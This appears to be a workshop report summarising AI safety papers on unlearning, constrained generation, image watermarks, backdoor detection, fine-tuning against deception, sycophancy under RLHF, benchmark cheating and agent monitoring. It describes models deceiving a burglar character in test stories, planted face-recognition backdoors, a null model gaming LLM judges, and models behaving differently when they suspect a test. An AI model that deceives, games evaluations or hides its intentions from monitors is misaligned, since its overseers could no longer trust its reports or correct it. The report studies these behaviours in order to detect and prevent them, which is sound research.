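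The best defence of unlearning is probably that suppression may be good enough when users can reach a model only through prompts, especially with a filter as well. Che and colleagues' figures support this, since prompt attacks raised the accuracy of the representation-rerouting model by only two points. This defence doesn't apply to models that people can download or to hosted models that customers can fine-tune.

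### Constrained text generation

Developers can also restrict what the model can write without changing its weights. They usually do this by blocking, at each step, every token that would break a rule. This guarantees that the output obeys the rule, but the model may have already started a bad sentence. For example, blocking a swear word after "He's full of" changes only the end of the sentence.

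*Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2024), another of the selected talks, presented a method that considers the whole sentence when applying a rule, such as a ban on the word "hates".

1. The user writes the rule as a short Python function. Software turns it into a circuit of AND and OR gates that represents every allowed sentence.
2. The language model writes a sentence with no restrictions, such as "He hates dogs".
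3. For each position, the method calculates how likely every possible word is if the rest of the sentence stays the same. The middle word might be "hates" with a probability of 60%, "loves" with 30% and "walks" with 10%.
4. The method treats the positions as independent, feeds these probabilities into the circuit and draws an allowed sentence. With "hates" excluded, "loves" rises to 75% and "walks" to 25%.
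5. It repeats this to get several candidates, gives each a weight, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.

The weights are needed because real words in a sentence are not independent. If ỹ is the original sentence, y the allowed one and α the rule, the weight is

w = p(y) · p_y(ỹ) / (p(ỹ) · p_ỹ(y | α))

where p is the language model's own probability and p_ỹ is the approximation built around ỹ in step 3. The weight favours sentences that the language model finds likely but the approximation rarely produces. With enough candidates, the result follows the model's own distribution, limited to allowed sentences. Step 3 is expensive, since a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens give about two million variants to score.

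Ahmed and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3 8B with a list of banned words and the RealToxicityPrompts collection. Given several attempts at each toxic prompt, the model produced at least one toxic continuation for 38.3% of them. Ordinary word blocking reduced this to 32.4%, and the new method reduced it to 28.0% with almost no loss of fluency. This is a useful improvement from a simple word list, but the guarantee covers only the listed words. None of them appeared in the output, but much of it was still toxic.

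The method also solved every Sudoku in a test set, compared with 26.2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 44.9% for GPT-4o mini. That comparison is not very informative, because the puzzles had only ten empty cells and the constraint was the rules of Sudoku themselves, so any output that obeyed them had to be correct if the puzzle had one solution. A test on finding the path with the lowest total weight across a game map is more convincing, because a valid path doesn't necessarily have the lowest weight. The method raised a small neural network's accuracy on this test from 62.0% to 78.1%, compared with 69.1% for drawing many unrestricted samples and choosing among them.

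*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of token-by-token blocking and adds that it is slow. Its method still works one token at a time, but it checks far fewer tokens against the rule and uses weights to correct the bias across the whole text. It needs more checks when the rule forces the model further from what it would otherwise have written, so stronger models need fewer.

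### A watermark in the initial noise

Many hidden watermarks that identify generated content slightly reduce the quality or variety of images, which gives companies a reason not to use them. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) describes a way to avoid this by putting the signal in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. Dawn Song, who co-authored the poster, was also an invited speaker at the workshop.

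For the model they used, Stable Diffusion 2.1, the noise consists of 16,384 numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Each is equally likely to be positive or negative. Gunn and colleagues keep the random sizes but take the signs from a pseudorandom code, a tool introduced in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024):

z_i = c_i · |y_i|

Here y_i is an ordinary random number and c_i is +1 or −1 from a newly drawn codeword. The model then turns the noise z into an image as usual. In simplified terms, the secret key needed for detection is a list of groups of three positions, and a codeword is a string of signs chosen so that the three signs in most groups multiply to +1. Without the key, the signs should look like coin flips.

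"Undetectable" has a formal meaning here. Let A be any efficient algorithm that can request images, choose its prompts as it goes along, and finally output 1 if it thinks they are watermarked. For every constant c > 0,

|Pr[A = 1 with watermarked images] − Pr[A = 1 with ordinary images]| ≤ O(n^(−c))

where n is the number of noise values. In other words, the algorithm's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than any fixed power of n. This also protects quality, because any measure of quality that a computer could calculate efficiently would work as a detector if the watermark made it worse.

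To find the watermark, the detector runs the diffusion process backwards, estimates the original noise and checks the signs against the key. The estimate doesn't have to be exact. If 20% of the signs in a perfect codeword came out wrong, the product would still be positive in about 61% of the groups, compared with 50% for an unmarked image. That difference is easy to detect over many groups. The user chooses a maximum false-positive rate, and Gunn and colleagues prove that the detector stays within it for any image made independently of the key.

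With that rate set at 1%, the detector found the watermark in all unaltered images. The team tried ten kinds of removal attack, and none brought detection below 99% without a clear loss of quality. Heavy JPEG compression lowered detection to 94% but visibly blurred the images. The team also trained a neural network on 7,500 marked and 7,500 unmarked images to spot the watermark. It did no better than chance on new images, although it learned to recognise perfectly all the other watermarks they tested.

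The main limitation is that the proof does not cover the settings used in these experiments, and Gunn and colleagues say the scheme should not be used where undetectability is critical. Using groups of two positions instead of three makes the watermark harder to remove, but it also allows fast detection without the secret key. The team claims the best robustness only among the three schemes that affect image quality least, so some watermarks that damage quality more may survive certain attacks better. Members of the public can't check an image themselves because detection needs the key, so Gunn and colleagues suggest giving it to large platforms such as Meta and X.

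*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) notes that noise recovery is imperfect even for unedited images, so the code always has to correct some errors. It also argues that pseudorandom codes are formally necessary for watermarks that are both robust and undetectable.

*Reject and Report* (2026) addresses forgery, which Gunn and colleagues tested only briefly. Its scheme stores an index number in the signs of the noise values. It then generates a first version of the image, computes a short fingerprint of it, and hides the fingerprint in the sizes of the noise values before generating the final image. If someone changed what the image shows but kept the watermark, the fingerprint should no longer match.

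## Honesty, learned behaviour and the reliability of evaluations

The last two selected talks covered honesty in AI agents and the detection of backdoors. Related posters looked at whether models can describe what they have learned, why training can reward pleasing answers over true ones, and how easily benchmark scores can mislead.

### Self-other overlap

A language model may give a false answer even when it has the right one. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) at the company AE Studio tried to reduce this by fine-tuning language models to process text about themselves and text about others more similarly. The idea comes from neuroscience. Brain responses to one's own distress and to other people's overlap more in people who have performed extreme acts of altruism, and less in people with psychopathic traits.

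The main test is a short story in which the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. One room holds a cheap object and another holds an expensive one that both of them want to steal. Only the model knows which object is in which room. Bob asks where the expensive object is, and the model's answer counts as deception if it points him to the room with the cheap one.

For training, the team wrote pairs of prompts that match except for the person involved. One prompt gives the model the goal of stealing an item and mentions suggesting a room to itself. In the other, Bob has the goal and the model would suggest a room to Bob. The model processes both prompts, and the loss compares its activations (the numbers it computes internally) at one chosen layer:

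L = (1/d) · Σ (a_i − b_i)²

Here a_i and b_i are the activations for the first and second prompts, and d is the number of activations. Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces L. The loss has no term for honesty or correct answers. The idea is that a model has no motive to mislead itself, so if it handles Bob's question like its own, it should tell Bob the truth.

The team trained each model five times and tested every result on 250 versions of the story, with objects and rooms that had not appeared in training. They also measured general ability with MT-Bench, a benchmark scored out of 10.

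| Model | Deception before | With a request to be honest | Deception after fine-tuning | MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% | 7.26, 7.30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% | 8.81, 8.40 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% | 8.96, 8.50 |

Asking the models to be honest to Bob made almost no difference, but fine-tuning made a large one. Fine-tuning lowered the two bigger models' MT-Bench scores by less than half a point.

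The evidence that greater overlap caused the change is weaker. These models alternate between attention layers, which combine information from different words, and MLP layers, which process each word separately. Across the MLP layers, the difference between "self" and "other" activations fell by 27% in Mistral and 47% in CalmeRys, but did not change in Gemma. The team then measured Gemma's attention layers and found a fall of about 30%, but this result is less convincing because the loss had acted directly on an attention layer.

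The training prompts also closely resemble the test prompts, and both include Bob and the planned theft. A model could do well by learning to name the room with the expensive object, without becoming more honest in general. When the team changed Bob's name or parts of the wording, average deception after fine-tuning was 12% for Mistral, 10% for Gemma and under 1% for CalmeRys. Two new stories are a better check. In "Treasure Hunt" the model can mislead a rival who is looking for something valuable, and in "Escape Room" it can deceive or help Bob when a key is hidden in one of two rooms.

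| Model | Treasure Hunt, before and after | Escape Room, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, workshop version | 98.4%, 57.8% | 100%, 94.6% |
| Mistral 7B, later version | 100%, 99.7% | 98.8%, 59.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100%, 0% | 98.8%, 6.6% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 99.6%, 0% | 100%, 0.5% |

In the workshop version, Carauleanu and colleagues tested only Mistral, and they compared its output probabilities instead of its activations to save computation. Deception in the burglar story fell from 95.2% to 15.9%, a drop similar to the one in the later version. But changing the loss reversed which of the new stories improved, so it is hard to predict where the training will carry over for this model. The bigger models tested later did well on both stories, which counts against the idea that they had only learned to name the room with the expensive object.

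Carauleanu and colleagues argue that larger models reason more coherently, and that pressure towards internal consistency may extend honesty to new situations. They accept that their scenarios are simplified, and propose testing the method on "sleeper agents", models that hide their intentions over a long period. That test matters because every scenario here gives the model a reason to deceive. A model that lies to Bob is pursuing the goal in its prompt, not misleading its own user on its own initiative.

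Another common worry is that a model needs to distinguish itself from others to be useful. To test whether the models still could, the team wrote a scenario in which the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and asked where Bob thinks it is. Mistral and Gemma answered correctly every time, and CalmeRys 95% of the time.

The team also tried the method on two small simulated agents that move around a plane with a real goal and a fake one. Only the blue agent knows which goal is real, so the red agent follows it. Blue learned to lure red to the fake goal when the team rewarded it for doing so. Fine-tuning for overlap made blue's movements much more like those of an agent with no incentive to deceive, even though the reward for deception stayed in place.

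Average overlap also distinguished the original deceptive agents from honest ones with 94% accuracy over a few hundred episodes and 100% over longer runs. "Overlap" here meant how little blue's activations changed when red came into view. An agent would have to react to red to help it as well as to trick it, so the measure might also flag a helpful agent.

### Backdoor detection with pairs of models

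A face-recognition model turns a photo into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for photos of the same person. An attacker who can tamper with the training data can add photos of an impostor with a trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern over the cheek, and label them as another person, the victim. The trained model works normally until the impostor shows the trigger, and then it produces the victim's embedding.

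Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, proposed running two models on every photo and checking whether they agree. Models trained separately use different numbers for the same face, so the method first translates one embedding into the other model's terms:

t = W·p + c

Here p is the first model's embedding and t is the translation. The team learned the matrix W and the vector c from unlabelled photos of faces, by making t point in nearly the same direction as r, the second model's embedding of the same photo. About 13,000 photos and a few seconds on a consumer graphics card were enough. The agreement score is the cosine similarity:

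s = (t · r) / (‖t‖ ‖r‖)

The score is 1 when t and r point in exactly the same direction. It is high for an ordinary photo because both embeddings represent the same face. If the photo contains the trigger, one embedding represents the victim and the other the impostor, so the score drops and the system can raise an alarm. This can work even if both models have backdoors, as long as the backdoors are different.

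The team used two models, FaceNet and InsightFace, and planted backdoors only in FaceNet. The table shows how often the system missed photos with a trigger, as a share of all such photos, at thresholds that gave false alarms on 1% or 5% of ordinary photos. The ranges cover two kinds of trigger and both directions of translation where the team tested them.

| Pair | Missed at 1% false alarms | Missed at 5% false alarms |
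|---|---|---|
| Two FaceNets, one with a backdoor | 1–13% | 0–4% |
| Two FaceNets, each with a backdoor | 12–31% | 2–4% |
| FaceNet with a backdoor, clean InsightFace | 32–49% | 2–13% |

Detection at the 1% threshold was much worse when the two models were of different types. This is a drawback because unrelated models should be harder to attack. Unnervik and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both, which is difficult if they come from different suppliers. The 5% threshold caught most attacks, but one false alarm in every twenty ordinary photos would be a lot at a border crossing. At that threshold, pairs with no backdoor also raised alarms on 13% to 31% of photos with a trigger pattern.

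Some of the misses may come from poor backdoors. The small trigger was hard to train, and only six networks with it met the team's standard, compared with 23 for the large one. Unnervik and colleagues expect a more effective backdoor to be easier to detect, because it moves the embedding closer to the victim's and further from the impostor's, but they have not yet confirmed this. The method also requires running two models all the time, and an alarm doesn't show which of them has the backdoor.

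The study is about face recognition, an odd subject for a workshop on generative models, and did not include any text or image generators. The method should also work on other models that produce embeddings, but it would be harder to apply to chatbot text, since two chatbots can give different but equally good answers to the same question.

### Models that describe their own behaviour

Model pairing can flag hidden behaviour only when someone uses the trigger. Finding it earlier would be better, and one possible way is to ask the model about it.

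In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples that follow a policy, such as preferring risky options, without stating it. The models could then describe the policy in words, for example "I take risky options". The prompt contained no examples of the behaviour and the fine-tuning data contained no descriptions of it, so the models could not have copied the answer from either. They could also report different policies for different simulated people, and policies, such as backdoors, that apply only when certain tokens appear in the prompt. A longer version, *Tell me about yourself* (2025), used direct questions to look for backdoors.

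Two of the poster's researchers, James Chua and Owain Evans, had also worked on *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), a study of whether models have special access to facts about themselves. The researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model trained on the same data did. If the predictions depended only on patterns in that data, both models should have done equally well. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed too. A later study, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), examines how little is needed for a model to become aware of its learned behaviour, and what happens inside the model.

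A model's ability to describe its learned behaviour is useful to an auditor only if the model answers truthfully. A model that can describe a hidden goal could also deny having it, and Betley and colleagues' models had no obvious reason to conceal their preference for risk. Fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour also leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations, most of which disappear when ordinary text is mixed into the training data. Narrowly fine-tuned models may therefore be easier to examine than a commercial chatbot, whose training is much more varied.

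### Feedback after the consequences

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers with high predicted scores. The raters usually judge an answer before they know what would happen if someone followed its advice.

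Suppose a customer asks a shopping chatbot whether a printer works with an old laptop, and the chatbot has no information about it. If the customer rated the answer immediately, a confident "yes" might get five stars and an admission of uncertainty three, so training would favour the "yes". If the customer instead rated the answer after buying the printer and failing to connect it, the "yes" might get one star, and training would favour admitting uncertainty.

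Waiting for real consequences would be slow and expensive, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. The evaluator sees a plausible outcome of following the chatbot's advice before giving feedback, which changes the answers the chatbot learns to give. The rest of the training can stay much the same.

In simulations of three kinds of consultancy task and in experiments with people, this produced significantly more useful advice than standard RLHF did, while user satisfaction remained high. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over from one task to another. Measuring both usefulness and satisfaction is important because a customer can be very happy with a wrong answer, so satisfaction alone can't reveal the original problem.

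The feedback can only be as good as the simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues note that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough for decisions with several stages and long-term effects. It is easy to tell whether a printer has connected, but the results of financial or medical advice may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the advice.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* describes a more recent approach, which adds a lie detector at the same stage of training. The detector reads the model's activations to help label which of two answers is better, and the labels then train the reward model as usual. The detector takes no part in the later reinforcement learning, so the model is less likely to learn to disguise its activations. A penalty for moving too far from the model's original responses gives further protection. The researchers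 tested how well the method works as models grow, using pairs of truthful and deceptive answers and models from 0.6 billion to 405 billion parameters. The method deals with cases where the model has the correct information but states something else, while hindsight could also penalise an honest mistake.

### Errors and cheating in benchmarks

All these methods need to be tested, and many tests use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) showed that these judges can be manipulated. They submitted a "null model" that returns the same text whatever the question. It achieved an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 on MT-Bench, which put it among the top-ranked models.

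The MT-Bench score is higher than any model's in the self-other overlap study, which also used the benchmark to measure general ability. That study's results may still be sound, since its training did not aim at high scores from a judge. The risk of a misleading score is greater when a company has a commercial reason to score well and can adjust its model's style to suit the benchmark.

Benchmark designers had already tried to make cheating harder. The AlpacaEval figure is a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for judges' preference for longer answers, and other designers had introduced ways to separate style from content. The null model got past these measures. A check for repeated answers would catch this trick, but Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a language model to write cheating responses that are harder to notice, and they call for better defences.

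LLM judges can also be unreliable when nobody is cheating. The workshop programme includes two other posters on bias in these judges, one about judges that favour their own output. In the past-tense study, two judges disagreed widely about how often the same model gave harmful answers.

Benchmarks with fixed correct answers do not need a judge, but some of the "correct" answers are wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A perfect model would score 95%, so developers may dismiss the last few points as noise. A model that gets 20 of the other questions wrong would score about 93%. Its real mistakes are mixed in with correct answers that were marked wrong, and a company that needs a reliable model has no easy way to separate them.

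Joshua Vendrow and three colleagues at MIT presented *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* at the workshop. By February 2025 they had retitled the paper *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* In this version, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised examples from 15 popular benchmarks to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. The best models of the time still failed on some simple tasks, including elementary-school maths problems. The models also consistently got certain kinds of problem wrong, and developers can investigate these patterns more easily than scattered errors.

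Clean labels make a high score more meaningful, but producing them takes careful work for each benchmark. They also don't help with open-ended answers, which have no single correct label.

### Models that suspect a test

Even a carefully designed test can give misleading results if the model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. Researchers have tried to measure this suspicion by questioning models directly, but a model that hides its intentions could also hide its suspicion.

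If a model recognises a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use, though it may behave the same way in both. The story about Bob the burglar would be particularly easy to recognise as a test.

One alternative is to watch models during real work. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that such oversight matters because developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will behave as intended. Recent incidents, one during the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes don't. Companies commonly have one language model review another's actions, and often its written reasoning, so that they can block harmful steps. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the institute's post, that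 many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.
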